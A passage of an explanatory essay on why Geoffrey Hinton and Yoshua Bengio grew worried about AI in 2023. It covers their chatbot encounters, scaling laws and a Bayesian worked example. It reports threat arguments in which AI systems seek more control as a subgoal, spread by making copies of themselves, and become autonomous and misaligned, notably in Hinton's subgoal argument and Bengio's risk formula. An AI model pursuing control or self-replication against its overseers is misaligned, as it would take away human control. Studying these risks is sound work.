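# Why deep learning pioneers became worried about AI in 2023, and what their encounters with chatbots showed

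## The people, the systems and the question

In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who laid the foundations of modern artificial intelligence, said publicly that they had changed their minds about it. Both had thought that machines would take decades or longer to match human intelligence. By August both estimated 5 to 20 years, and both warned that the outcome might be catastrophic. Among their reasons, Hinton cited a Google language model that explained why a joke was funny, and Bengio cited several months of using ChatGPT and then the stronger GPT-4.

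People disagree about how much such encounters count as evidence. They may have given the two men new information. Published measurements may already have shown everything the men saw, and using the systems only made it feel real. Or the encounters may have misled them, because a program that understands very little can give fluent answers.

### The people

Hinton took up neural networks as a graduate student in Edinburgh in the 1970s, when few people believed in the idea. A neural network consists of simple computing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. It learns from examples through a training procedure that gradually changes these strengths to reduce the network's mistakes. Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers of units. In the 1980s Hinton and his colleagues proposed backpropagation, an algorithm for this training, and in 2012 he and two students built a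 network that learned to identify objects in photographs. Google bought their company the next year, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*, and Hinton then divided his time between Google and the University of Toronto.

Bengio is a professor at the University of Montreal. Yann LeCun, the third member of the group, is a professor at New York University and was for years the chief AI scientist at Facebook, later Meta. LeCun did postdoctoral research under Hinton and worked with Bengio at Bell Labs in the early 1990s, according to GeekWire. In March 2019, the Association for Computing Machinery named the three joint winners of the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing (ACM, 2019). Four years later, Hinton and Bengio were raising an alarm that LeCun rejected, although all three were experts in the field and could read the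 same papers.

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University best known for *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), was for many years a prominent critic of this kind of AI. In Quartz's *Q&A* (2017) he said that he did not think existing systems were intelligent, and gave the example of Google Translate, which had turned a German sentence about a maid bringing in the soup into "The maid entered the soup." He also warned of the Eliza effect, the human habit of assuming that any machine that handles words is thinking.

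Hofstadter kept testing these systems, and in June 2022 he and a colleague asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known language model, absurd questions. When they asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, it answered 18 hours and 33 minutes. Hofstadter called the system "cluelessly clueless" in *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*. About a year later he told the interviewer Amy Jo Kim, in *Doug Hofstadter*, that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. So using these systems firsthand does not always push a person's views in the same direction.

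### Language models, benchmarks and scaling laws

A language model is a program that predicts the next word in a text. Its developers have it guess each word in an enormous quantity of writing from the words before, and adjust its parameters (the connection strengths described above) to improve the guesses. The writing includes people explaining jokes, doing sums and arguing legal cases, though no step of the training targets these skills. Kearns (2026) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that a program that gets better at predicting such text also gets better at modelling what human thinking produces. Whether that amounts to thinking is contested.

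To use such a model, a person writes a task, perhaps with a few solved examples, and the model continues the text. A chatbot is a language model trained further to answer questions and hold a conversation.

One way to find out what a model can do is to ask it things and form an impression. Kearns calls this method anecdotal and neither very scalable nor scientific. The standard alternative is a benchmark, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines as a standardised test for comparing AI systems on a fixed set of tasks. Anyone can rerun a public benchmark and check the score.

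Benchmarks have problems too. Test questions leak into the training text, so a model can score well by recalling the answers, and the answer keys contain mistakes. Several groups of researchers have found that a trivial change, such as new names in an arithmetic problem, can shift a score drastically. Testers can avoid leakage by using held-out questions, which the system cannot have seen in training. An amateur with a chatbot has an advantage here, since a joke she made up this morning is not on any website. But she tries only a few jokes, and she picks them herself.

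A benchmark score describes a model that already exists. Scaling laws are about the next one. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models of different sizes and measured how badly each predicted text that they had kept out of training. Their measure of error, called the loss, depends on the probability that the model gave to whatever actually came next: a confident correct guess costs little, a surprise costs a lot. When data and training time were ample, the loss fell with model size along a smooth curve:

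L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant fitted to the measurements. Because the exponent is small, doubling the model's size lowers the loss by only about 5%. Making it ten times larger lowers the loss by about 16%, and a hundred times larger by about 30%. Kaplan and his colleagues found curves of the same shape when they varied the amount of data or computing power.

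These laws are regularities that researchers observe over a certain range, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions against treating them as universal theorems, since the slope can differ from one regime to another. The largest models that Kaplan and his colleagues measured had about 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-3, which came out the same year, had 175 billion, so forecasting its loss from the curve required extending the line more than a hundredfold.

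The other limit is that the curve gives a model's average error in guessing words, not the size at which a model will first explain a joke. Someone could have believed the scaling law completely in 2020 and still have had no firm opinion about whether a model would be able to explain jokes in 2022. Published scores on particular tasks come closer to the abilities people care about. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) reproduced a chart of average accuracy over 42 benchmarks, which rose steadily with model size, and noted that GPT-3 beat purpose-built systems on some tasks and lost to them on others. Loss curves, benchmark scores and figures for the growth of the models make up the trend data, the published record against which one can compare the pioneers' surprise. By Kearns's account, the computing power used to train language models rose tenfold about every five years until 2017,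 and has risen tenfold about every 1.2 years since then.

### From GPT-3 to the extinction statement

The events fall within three years.

- May 2020: Brown, Ziegler and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, presented GPT-3, more than 100 times the size of its predecessor GPT-2. Human judges had difficulty telling its news articles from ones that people had written. On some tests it still struggled.
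- April 2022: Google researchers published a paper on PaLM, a larger language model, which included its explanations of jokes.
- November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT, the event to which Time traced Bengio's change of outlook. It reached 100 million monthly users in two months, as Mannie (2023) reported for Global News.
- March 2023: OpenAI released GPT-4. Later in the month some 1,400 people, among them Elon Musk, put their names to an open letter asking companies to stop work for at least six months on any system more powerful than GPT-4. Bengio signed. Hinton did not, because he thought that the United States should not stop while countries such as China went on.
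- May 2023: Hinton announced that he was leaving Google, so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without reflecting on the company.
- May 2023: researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence statement urging the world to take the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as nuclear war.

Much of the argument comes from the order of the first three entries. The GPT-3 paper came out two and a half years before ChatGPT's public release, and the joke explanations were published seven months before it.

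### How soon, and how dangerous

The phrase "worried about AI" covers two beliefs. The first is about capability, or how soon there will be human-level AI, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Sources define human-level AI differently, and Hinton tends to speak of machines becoming more intelligent than people, which is a higher threshold. The second is about danger, or what would happen if such AI arrived, and in particular how large the existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of human control over the future) would be.

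A person can change their mind about how soon human-level AI will arrive without changing their mind about how dangerous it would be, and vice versa. LeCun objected in 2023 to the idea that machines would dominate people merely because they were smarter. That objection is about danger, and it would apply equally if human-level AI were due next year. Bengio had been in roughly the opposite position. He read Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, a book about losing control of superhuman machines, before it came out in 2019. He understood the argument but went on with his work, largely because he thought such machines were decades to centuries away, as he explains in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. His estimate of the timing changed four years later. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio (2023) treats the timing of superhuman AI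 and the harm it could do as separate points in his case for concern.

AI can also be dangerous to different degrees, and people can be alarmed about it without thinking that disaster is probable. The philosopher Karina Vold signed the extinction statement, yet she told Mannie that it was "much more likely that everything's going to be fine".

Both beliefs remain unsettled. Bengio now chairs an international scientific assessment of AI, and Hinton is one of its senior advisers. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judge it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at its present pace or accelerate dramatically.

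An encounter with a chatbot, such as watching it explain a joke, gives some evidence about what machines can do but very little about whether people could keep control of a much more capable machine. The example that follows therefore deals only with capability.

### A worked example

All the numbers here are invented. They serve to show what the disagreement is about.

In 2022, Ruth thinks there is a 20% chance of human-level AI within 20 years. She then sees a language model explain a joke that is new to it. How much she should change her estimate depends on how much more she would expect this if human-level AI were near than if it were not. Suppose the chance that some model can explain a new joke by 2022 is 0.5 if human-level AI is less than 20 years away and 0.05 if it is further off. The likelihood ratio, 0.5 / 0.05 = 10, measures the strength of the evidence.

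Using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, Ruth multiplies the odds by this ratio. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by ten gives odds of 10 to 4, which is a probability of 10 / (10 + 4), or about 71%. Without making a mistake, Ruth has gone from thinking human-level AI unlikely within 20 years to thinking it likely because of one joke.

Her overall worry also grows, even if her view of how dangerous human-level AI would be stays the same. If she thinks it would carry a 10% chance of catastrophe, her estimate of the chance that it arrives within the 20 years and causes one rises from 2% to about 7%.

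Omar also started at 20%, but he reads the technical literature. He has seen published examples of models explaining jokes, has reasoned as Ruth did, and is already at 71% when he tries a model himself. Because he knows the ability exists, he expects the trial to succeed either way, with probability 0.95 if human-level AI is near and 0.90 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is about 1.06, so a successful trial raises his odds from 2.5 to about 2.64 and his belief from 71% to 73%. The increase is small because he had already counted this evidence.

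Omar's experiment was still worth doing, because a failure would have taught him more than a success. If the model had failed, the ratio would have been 0.05 to 0.10, and his estimate would have dropped to about 56%. But if the model succeeds and he comes away at 90%, either he had never really taken in what he read, or the vividness of the experience has moved him further than the evidence justifies.

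Ruth could be making a different error. Her calculation depends heavily on the 0.05, the chance of seeing a joke explained in a world where human-level AI is far off, and she has no good way to measure it. If a system can produce convincing explanations by drawing on the many similar texts in its training data, the true figure might be 0.4. The ratio would then be 1.25, and she should have raised her estimate from 20% to about 24%.

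The dispute over Hinton and Bengio is largely about which of these two people they resembled. Their positions suggest they were more like Omar. Hinton worked at the company that built PaLM, and Bengio's earlier research on attention, a technique that lets a network weigh different parts of its input, contributed to the design of nearly every current language model. Yet Bengio wrote that ChatGPT's command of language was "completely unexpected" for himself and many others, and Omar would have had no reason to write that.

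## How Geoffrey Hinton explained his change of mind

Hinton told the New York Times on 1 May 2023 that he was leaving Google, and he spent much of that month explaining himself to other journalists. His answers overlap a good deal, but they differ in ways that matter for judging whether a chatbot changed his mind or only gave him a good anecdote for explaining the change.

He gave his fullest list of reasons in an American television interview, PBS's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the "Existential Threat" of AI* (2023), which aired on 9 May. Asked whether there had been a tipping point, Hinton said there had been several ingredients. A year or two earlier, he had used Google's language model PaLM, and it could explain why his jokes were funny. He had treated jokes as a test of whether such systems understood anything, and the result left him "slightly shocked". He also said that systems like ChatGPT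 had thousands of times more basic common-sense knowledge than any person, yet held it in about a trillion connection strengths, while the brain has about 100 trillion. To Hinton this suggested that they had a better way of getting information into the connections. Finally, a couple of months before the interview, he had become convinced that brains learn less well than digital systems, in particular because brains cannot exchange information quickly.

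Only the joke example clearly comes from Hinton's own encounter with a chatbot. His comparison of size relies on an impression of how much chatbots know and rough counts of connections, and he could have made his argument about learning without using a chatbot.

In other interviews that month, Hinton emphasized different reasons. Speaking to MIT Technology Review, he focused on GPT-4 and said he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people (quoted in Fortune, 2023). He told the Guardian that the past year's rapid progress had persuaded him to take the danger seriously, according to *Geoffrey Hinton*, the German version of the interview in der Freitag. When Ben Lazarus of the Spectator asked what had changed, Hinton relied mainly on PaLM's explanation of a joke, concluding from it that "this might just be a much better form of intelligence"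 (*The godfather of AI*, Lazarus, 2023).

Hinton's figures also changed. He said GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than a person in MIT Technology Review, a thousand times more in a conference talk that week, and thousands of times more in the later PBS interview. Nobody had measured the quantity, so his comparison rests on an impression.

Hinton said on PBS that digital intelligence might be "already better" than human intelligence. But according to Fortune (2023), he told the BBC that chatbots were not more intelligent than people as far as he could tell, and that GPT-4 was far ahead in general knowledge but behind in reasoning. These statements are compatible if "better" refers to how the systems learn, which most of his argument is about, and "more intelligent" refers to what they could do that spring.

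### Which joke, which system and when

Hinton also spoke to Wired in May 2023. He said that a few months earlier he had asked PaLM to explain a joke he had just made up, and the clarity of the answer astonished him. For years he had told people it would be a long time before AI could explain why a joke was funny, and he called that ability "a kind of litmus test". He also told Wired that he used to think machines would overtake people in 30 to 50 years, but now thought 5 to 20 more likely.

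The litmus test counts in Hinton's favour because, by his own account, he had told others in advance that explaining jokes was hard and that machines were far from doing it, rather than deciding it was hard after a machine had impressed him. Using a joke he had just invented was also close to a held-out test, though PaLM's training text probably contained similar jokes. Whether explaining a joke takes understanding is disputed.

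The dates do not match. Counting back from May 2023, "a year or two ago" means between the spring of 2021 and the spring of 2022. The later end of that range fits PaLM, which Google's researchers described in April 2022. "A few months ago" means the winter of 2022–23, around when ChatGPT appeared. Google gave outside developers access to PaLM only in March 2023, but Hinton worked there and presumably had access earlier.

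The chatbot also differs between accounts. In Rothman's New Yorker profile *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (November 2023), Hinton uses ChatGPT. He had settled on "Fox News is an oxy moron" as his refusal of a Fox News interview request, and he asked ChatGPT to explain it. It first answered that the sentence implied that Fox News was fake news. After Hinton pointed out the space before "moron", it suggested that Fox News was addictive, like the drug OxyContin. Rothman reports that Hinton was astonished, though a sceptic would notice that ChatGPT needed the hint. ChatGPT also explains jokes and solves brain teasers in Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine*, a profile from the same autumn.

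CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI understanding* quotes Hinton as saying on the Big Technology Podcast, in the first half of 2026, that a combination of two things had made him realise how dangerous the technology was. One was seeing chatbots explain jokes, particularly the chatbots Google had produced before OpenAI's. This supports the earlier date and the Google system.

Hinton probably tried jokes on chatbots on several occasions. He tried them on a Google model in 2022, perhaps again that winter, and on ChatGPT after its release, and he told different interviewers about different occasions. If so, none of the accounts is false, but no single encounter deserves the importance that headlines gave it.

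Hinton told Wired that he did not remember the joke, so other people cannot try it on another model, search PaLM's training text for something similar or judge how good the explanation was. He also did not say how many jokes he had tried or how often PaLM had failed. His story is compatible with one success in one attempt or one in twenty, which would be very different evidence.

### Why copying matters

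The argument about learning is easier to check because it does not depend on anyone's memory. It starts from the fact that a neural network's knowledge lies in its connection strengths, which a digital computer stores as numbers in a file. Anyone with the file can run the same network on another machine, and it will behave the same way.

In an example with invented numbers, two identical copies of a network with three connections learn on separate machines. One copy reads medical textbooks, and its training calls for changing the strengths of the connections by +0.2, 0 and −0.1. The other reads law, and its training calls for changes of 0, +0.4 and +0.1. The machines average these changes and apply the result, +0.1, +0.2 and 0, to both copies. The copies are still identical, and each now has part of what the other learned without having read the other's books. On PBS, Hinton described the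 same process with one model on 10,000 pieces of hardware. If each copy reads for a day, the model gets more than 27 years of reading.

This works only because the copies are identical. An instruction to strengthen the second connection by 0.4 is useful to a network whose second connection does the same job. It would be useless to a network with different wiring, and no two brains are wired the same way. People therefore have to share what they know through language, which Hinton estimated carries hundreds of bits a second, compared with trillions for digital copies. At 300 bits a second, conveying one trillion bits would take just over a century of continuous talk. According to Sara Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, he told the conference audience that if he had learned a lot of quantum mechanics, getting someone else to understand it would be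 long and painful.

Pooled experience can also reveal patterns too rare for one learner to notice. Hinton's example was a doctor who had seen 100 million patients, including dozens with a condition that most doctors never see. And if a computer breaks, its owners can restore its knowledge by loading the same numbers onto another one, whereas a person's knowledge is lost when they die.

Hinton sometimes overstated the argument. He told the conference, "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it." That is true of copies during training, but developers released the chatbots of 2023 after training them, and a copy talking to one user learned nothing from another copy's conversations. Rothman notes that brains, by contrast, keep learning.

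The claim that digital systems have a better learning procedure is also weaker than the claim about copying. Hinton's PBS figures, if taken at face value, mean that a chatbot stores at least 100,000 times more knowledge in each connection than a brain does. But he was counting knowledge that people write down, and a brain also uses its connections to see, balance and move. The chatbot had also read far more than any person could, so it may know more because it read more, not because it learned more from each page. LeCun gave Rothman an example in which a person gains more skill from each hour of experience than a machine does. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving cars have taken hundreds of engineers and hundreds of thousands of hours of training.

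Hinton's copying argument holds even if he was wrong about the brain's learning procedure. If a digital system learned no faster than a person from each page, ten thousand copies pooling what they learned would still cover more material than any person could in a lifetime.

### The brain-like computers

Hinton came to this argument through his own research. During his last years at Google he tried to design computers that worked more like brains, mainly to save energy. An ordinary digital computer stores a network's connection strengths as numbers and uses a lot of power to fetch and multiply them. Hinton wanted analog chips, in which the strength of a connection would be how easily it conducts electricity. He told Rothman that this could cut a system's power use from a megawatt to 30 watts, roughly what he says a brain uses.

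The drawback was that nobody could copy what such a chip had learned. Its knowledge would be tied to that piece of hardware and lost with it, so Hinton called the approach "mortal computing". Each new machine would have to learn for itself, or, as he put it, "go to school".

In what researchers call distillation, one neural network learns from the probabilities that another gives to all the possible answers, including the wrong ones. Rothman explains this with an art teacher. If the teacher says that a painting is a Titian, the student learns one fact. If the teacher adds that it looks surprisingly like a Raphael, the student also learns something about how the teacher sees paintings. Distillation conveys more than a list of correct answers would, but it is still far slower than copying a network directly.

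According to Toronto Life, the project went badly. As Hinton's system became more like a brain, it used less power but performed worse, and it transferred knowledge as slowly as a human teacher does. When asked how he came to believe that AI threatened humanity, Hinton began with this project. For half a century he had thought that the human brain would stay superior to AI for the foreseeable future. "That's what I believed last year, and the year before that," he said in September 2023.

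Hinton compared the digital and biological designs in a May 2023 talk at Cambridge titled *Two Paths to Intelligence*. His argument carries some weight because he had been trying to make the brain-like path work and had every reason to want it to succeed, so its failure was evidence against his own hopes. Neither a benchmark nor an afternoon with a chatbot provides that kind of evidence.

### From better learners to danger

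Hinton needed a separate argument for why a machine that learned better would be dangerous. He argued that people will want AI systems to carry out tasks as well as answer questions, and that a system has to set itself subgoals to do this efficiently. He thinks one subgoal, getting more control, helps with almost everything. He illustrated this for Lazarus with a baby who keeps dropping a spoon so that its mother will pick it up. The baby is learning to control her, because control makes its other aims easier to achieve.

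He added that he could think of hardly any case in which something less intelligent controls something more intelligent. His one example was a baby controlling its mother, which happens because evolution has made her unable to bear its crying. He also expected competition to make matters worse. If there were several such AI systems, the one that made the most copies of itself would win, and being kind to people might not help it do that.

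Critics can dispute each of these steps, as LeCun has, but none depends on anything Hinton saw a chatbot do. His encounters with chatbots could only make him think that such machines might arrive sooner, within the lifetimes of people now alive.

### What he had thought before

"I'd always kind of ignored the existential threat before," Hinton told Lazarus. His earlier worries were about how people would use AI. He detested autonomous weapons, had left a job in the United States over government funding of AI, and feared that leaders such as Vladimir Putin would use it to spread fake news. Rothman writes that when Hinton saw *The Terminator* in the 1980s, he was not troubled that the film's murderous computer was a neural network, and was pleased that someone thought the technology had promise.

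Hinton had already shortened his timeline once. Rothman describes him, during the decades when few people believed in neural networks, as working on something that might succeed a century later, after his death. Just before he changed his mind in 2023, his estimate was 30 to 50 years. The shift to 5 to 20 years was the second large step in the same direction, although he spoke of it as a sudden reversal.

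Most of this account comes from interviews Hinton gave after he had changed his mind, and people tend to remember their old opinions as tidier than they were. But one forecast dates from 2016, when he predicted that AI would read all medical scans within five years. According to a summary on Stellar Moments, he told the BBC in January 2026 that he had been "off by a factor of two or so, maybe even a factor of three". He had expected progress too soon, so he has not always underestimated machines, and someone sceptical of his "5 to 20" year forecast in 2023 could fairly have cited the earlier prediction.

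Hinton changed his mind before he spoke out. In March 2023, while he still worked at Google, CBS News asked him how likely AI was to wipe out humanity. "It's not inconceivable. That's all I'll say," he replied, according to Smithsonian Magazine. He told PBS that there was "not much" he could say after leaving Google that he could not have said a few months earlier.

Hinton gave Lazarus three reasons for leaving Google. He was 75 and found it harder to keep technical details in his head, he wanted to praise Google's conduct and would be more believable from outside, and he thought anyone who works for a company censors themselves a little. He denied leaving because Google was doing something wrong, telling PBS that this was close to the opposite of the truth. Since he left partly because of his age, his resignation is weaker evidence of how frightened he was than the headlines suggested.

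Journalists also gave different accounts of whether Hinton regretted his work. TIME wrote that he spoke of regretting his part in creating the technology. Lazarus quotes him as saying that he did not really have regrets, and that doing the work was a wise decision at the time. Rothman also reports that he had no regrets.

### How he has told the story since

Hinton's worry has since come to rest more on what happened after 2023 than on the events of that year. In April 2025 he told CBS that AI had developed even faster than he had expected, and gave as a reason the progress of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own (Nolan, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*). He also said that year that he had not believed a decade earlier that the field would get this far.

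On the Big Technology Podcast in 2026, Hinton repeated that AI had progressed faster than he expected. Kantrowitz's description of the episode, *AI Pioneer Geoffrey Hinton*, advertises an event on 18 June, so the conversation took place before then. In 2023 Hinton had told PBS that the question of sentience only confused the issue, but he now said that AI systems may already be conscious. He said he seldom stressed this because it made people less receptive to his warnings about safety. He was also more hopeful than he had been a year or two earlier that people could design AI systems that would care about them.

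In October 2026 he described another encounter. Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese report of a podcast interview, says that he discussed with GPT an idea for an algorithm from some 30 years earlier. Within minutes the system had designed an experiment, run the code and reported the results, which would once have taken him about a week. He still had to choose the question and decide what the answer meant. This is much better evidence than the joke, because the task was real and took a known amount of time, he was an expert in it, and a programmer could check the result by running the code again. In the same interview he said that governments might have only a year or two left to prepare.

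The language of Hinton's warnings has hardly changed since 2023. In May of that year he told Lazarus that it was as if aliens had landed and people had not quite noticed, because the aliens spoke such good English. In October 2026, answering Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who had attacked his predictions, he said that people were "creating alien beings" (Constantin 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). He used the image again in November (Kennedy 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*).

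Khaama Press' *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of Major AI Crisis by 2027* dates a further Guardian interview with him to 3 November 2026. TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off never developing it’* reports that he said he was not a "doomer" and that his gut feeling was that people were still in control, but also that humanity might have been better off without AI. That is darker than his remarks to the BBC in January, when he said that he would not undo his work because others would have developed the technology without him. The two views are compatible, since one is about the technology and the other about his own part in it. He also wanted companies to prove to an independent authority that a model did more good than harm before they released it, as drug makers must.

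In 2023 Hinton resisted giving Lazarus a probability and then offered 50%, reasoning that someone who understands very little about two alternatives should split the odds. In 2026 he told the Guardian that he gives numbers to show that the risk is serious. Nobody would board a bus that had a 10% chance of crashing, he said, according to Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*. Because he uses these figures to convey his ignorance and the seriousness of the risk, nobody can work out from them how much the joke affected his view of the risk.

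### How much the joke did

Going by the dates in the PBS interview, Hinton had seen PaLM explain his jokes by about the spring of 2022. He told Toronto Life that he still believed the brain was superior that year, and he told PBS that he became convinced otherwise only a couple of months before May 2023. If those dates are right, he knew PaLM could explain his jokes for most of a year without raising an alarm, so this was not enough by itself to change his mind. His phrase "slightly shocked" fits that reading.

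The Wired dating allows a different reading. If the decisive joke came in the winter of 2022–23, the encounter and the conviction fall within a few months of each other, and their order is little help in judging which one changed his mind. The earlier date has better support because it comes from Hinton's own words in a transcript, while the later date comes from a reporter's paraphrase. Hinton also said much the same in 2026, when he placed the Google chatbots before OpenAI's. But he was speaking loosely both times, and if he tried jokes more than once, both dates could be right.

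The argument about copying does not explain Hinton's change of mind by itself either. He had worked with digital networks since the 1980s and already knew that computers could copy them. For decades this did not alarm him, presumably because the networks were too weak to be a threat even if many copies pooled what they learned. He told Rothman that they "couldn't do anything better than a child could".

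The copying argument became alarming once digital networks seemed capable and the brain-like alternative seemed unlikely to overtake them soon. Hinton's failed work on analog hardware gave him reason to doubt the alternative. Language models showed him how capable digital networks had become, and he had chosen explaining a joke in advance as the sign of that. He needed some evidence of this kind, but it is harder to say whether he needed to see it for himself. The PaLM paper contained explanations of jokes that he could have read, and he has not said whether reading them would have had the same effect.

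The joke and the argument also support different parts of his new view. PaLM could explain jokes decades before Hinton expected a machine to, which is a reason to shorten a forecast, so the joke bears mainly on his move from 30–50 years to 5–20. The comparison of size also supports a shorter forecast, since it implies that machines need not be as large as a brain to match one. But a machine that explains a joke has only done what people do. Hinton based his further belief, that machines would go well past people and might replace them, on copying, pooled experience and knowledge that does not die. That reasoning did not depend on PaLM's ability to explain jokes.

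## How Yoshua Bengio and Douglas Hofstadter explained theirs

Bengio's reasons are easier to follow than Hinton's because he wrote them out himself. On 31 May 2023 the BBC ran a headline that he felt "lost" over his life's work. In August he published an essay explaining, step by step, how his views had changed. He began it by objecting that he had never said this to the BBC or anyone else. He had said that the situation was emotionally challenging for someone who had built a career and an identity around bringing something useful to society.

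### What Bengio believed before ChatGPT

Bengio had known for about ten years that some people feared AI could end humanity, including David Krueger, whose master's degree he supervised. He "didn't really pay too much attention", he told the journalist Garrison Lovely in Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, an interview from the autumn of 2023. In January 2016 MIT Technology Review had interviewed him for *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* (2016), and wrote under the headline that people who worried about dangerously intelligent machines misunderstood the state of computer science. A year later he went to a conference on beneficial AI, where researchers drew up the Asilomar Principles, a set of guidelines. When Conn asked him for the highlights in *Yoshua Bengio Interview* (2017), he began with the economists' talks.

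He may have been less indifferent than he remembers. In *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, an online discussion of the 2016 interview, a PhD student in his lab wrote that the two had talked about the issue several times and that Bengio "has moved on this issue". Either way, he had encountered the idea that AI could be dangerous well before he used a chatbot.

Bengio had accepted the argument of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* intellectually but, he writes, had not digested what it meant for him emotionally or for his career. He still thought AI research was good for the world on balance. The systems in his own lab were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them, and he expected society to benefit greatly long before any danger arose. He also assumed that dangerous AI was so far off that it would probably work differently from the systems of the time,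 which made it hard to design safety measures for it.

Every part of this reasoning depended on human-level AI being far off. If it were ten years away, its designers would probably use something like present methods, and the dangers might arrive along with the benefits. Someone who had accepted Russell's argument but took comfort in the distant date could become alarmed just by expecting human-level AI sooner.

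### Looking for failures

Bengio thought machines lacked slow, deliberate reasoning, which psychologists call system 2 and which people use to multiply 17 by 24 in their heads. Fast, intuitive thinking, such as finishing the phrase "salt and", is called system 1. Deep learning had become good at intuitive tasks such as recognising a face. Bengio had spent almost a decade trying to add reasoning, and had argued in papers that existing designs lacked some of what it requires.

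Bengio first looked for ChatGPT's failures. He found unusual questions that made it give incoherent answers, which suggested to him that it was still far from system 2 reasoning. Within a month or two, however, its performance increasingly impressed him. It sometimes invented facts or contradicted itself, but in most cases it produced "the appearance of reasoning". When GPT-4 came out in March, he thought it was clearly better at system 2 reasoning.

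Bengio's trial was more careful than Hinton's, at least as the two men describe them. He used the system for weeks and began by trying to break it, which gives some protection against the Eliza effect. But he did not publish his questions or say how often ChatGPT failed. The program changed little between December and January, so he had either seen more of what it could do or begun to give its failures less weight, and it is not clear from his essay which.

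GPT-4 gave Bengio another reason to change his mind. He thought OpenAI had probably kept the same basic design, and had only used more computing power and trained the model for longer or on more and better data. This was an expert's guess, because OpenAI had not disclosed how it built GPT-4. If he was right, his own papers had been too pessimistic, because reasoning had improved without the new ingredients he had thought necessary.

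Bengio's claims about language rest more on impression. In the spring he wrote in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* that systems like GPT-4 "currently pass the Turing test", in which a person chats by text and tries to tell whether the other party is a machine. By August he wrote more cautiously that top systems were essentially passing it "at some statistical threshold". He mentioned no experiment in either place.

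When Lovely asked what would be an early sign of machines with general intelligence, Bengio described a "regime change" that he thought had already happened. A user could explain a new game to one of the leading language models, give a few examples and have it play without further training. This ability was already the main subject of the GPT-3 paper in 2020. Bengio knew this line of work better than almost anyone, since in 2003 he had shown that neural networks could learn patterns in language by predicting the next word, as TIME notes. But GPT-3 was less reliable than its successors, so the quality of their results may still have been new to him.

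Krueger was less surprised. In the same online discussion, about six years after the 2016 interview, he wrote that progress had been about as fast as he would have expected, or "maybe a bit faster". He thought GPT-3 had changed people's views somewhat.

### Five to twenty years

In August 2023, Bengio estimated with 90% confidence that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years. In June, in his list of questions and answers on catastrophic risks, he had given the same range for superhuman AI with 95% confidence, and said his earlier range was 20 to 100 years. Using one range for both makes sense given his view that machines would surpass people almost as soon as they matched them, for the reasons Hinton had given about digital computers. But the change from 95% to 90% within two months suggests that the percentages are rough. The range runs from 2028 to 2043, so nobody can yet say whether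 he was right.

He gave a more detailed version on The New Yorker Radio Hour in 2023. He said most AI researchers had expected something like the competence of ChatGPT and GPT-4 in perhaps 10 or 20 years and human-level AI in perhaps 50, which implies a gap of 30 to 40 years between the two. If the only change had been ChatGPT's early arrival, his estimate for human-level AI should have dropped to 30 to 40 years. He lowered it to 5 to 20 years, so he must also have concluded that less work remained than he had thought, or that the field would do it faster.

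He had two reasons for thinking so. Language models had become this competent "simply because of scale", he wrote in June, so minor changes to the algorithms might close the rest of the gap within a few years. He had also been working for over two years on a new way to train large networks that might give them system 2 abilities. After he saw GPT-4, it "started to dawn" on him that the missing piece might be close.

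Bengio's estimate was more than a reaction to a chatbot because it drew on his own research, which most people outside his lab did not know about. That also made the estimate harder for others to check. Researchers tend to be optimistic about their own projects, and Bengio had not yet shown that his could close the gap.

On 25 July 2023 Bengio described the same change to a United States Senate subcommittee. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) he wrote that all three winners of the 2018 Turing Award (Hinton, LeCun and himself) had revised their estimates and now thought human-level AI plausible within "a few years to a couple of decades". By Bengio's account, Hinton believed that researchers probably already had the necessary ingredients, while Bengio and LeCun thought that machines still lacked aspects of reasoning. LeCun did not share the others' alarm, so if Bengio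 reported LeCun's view correctly, a shorter estimate was not enough to cause it.

### From the date to the danger

Russell had persuaded Bengio that making a superhuman machine safe was not easy. After ChatGPT and GPT-4, Bengio thought such a machine might come in five years. He put the two together, which he described to Lovely as "one plus one equals two", and concluded that people might soon build something they did not know how to control.

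His question-and-answer list includes a formula that keeps the two beliefs apart. He asked experts to estimate four probabilities, assuming no major change in regulation:

- P_A: within 10 years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company could afford.
- P_B: if so, someone will deliberately tell it to do something catastrophic.
- P_C: if so, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, so that it pursues harmful goals which nobody intended.
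- P_D: existing defences will protect people anyway.

The risk of catastrophe is then approximately

P_A × (1 − (1 − P_B) × (1 − P_C)) × (1 − P_D)

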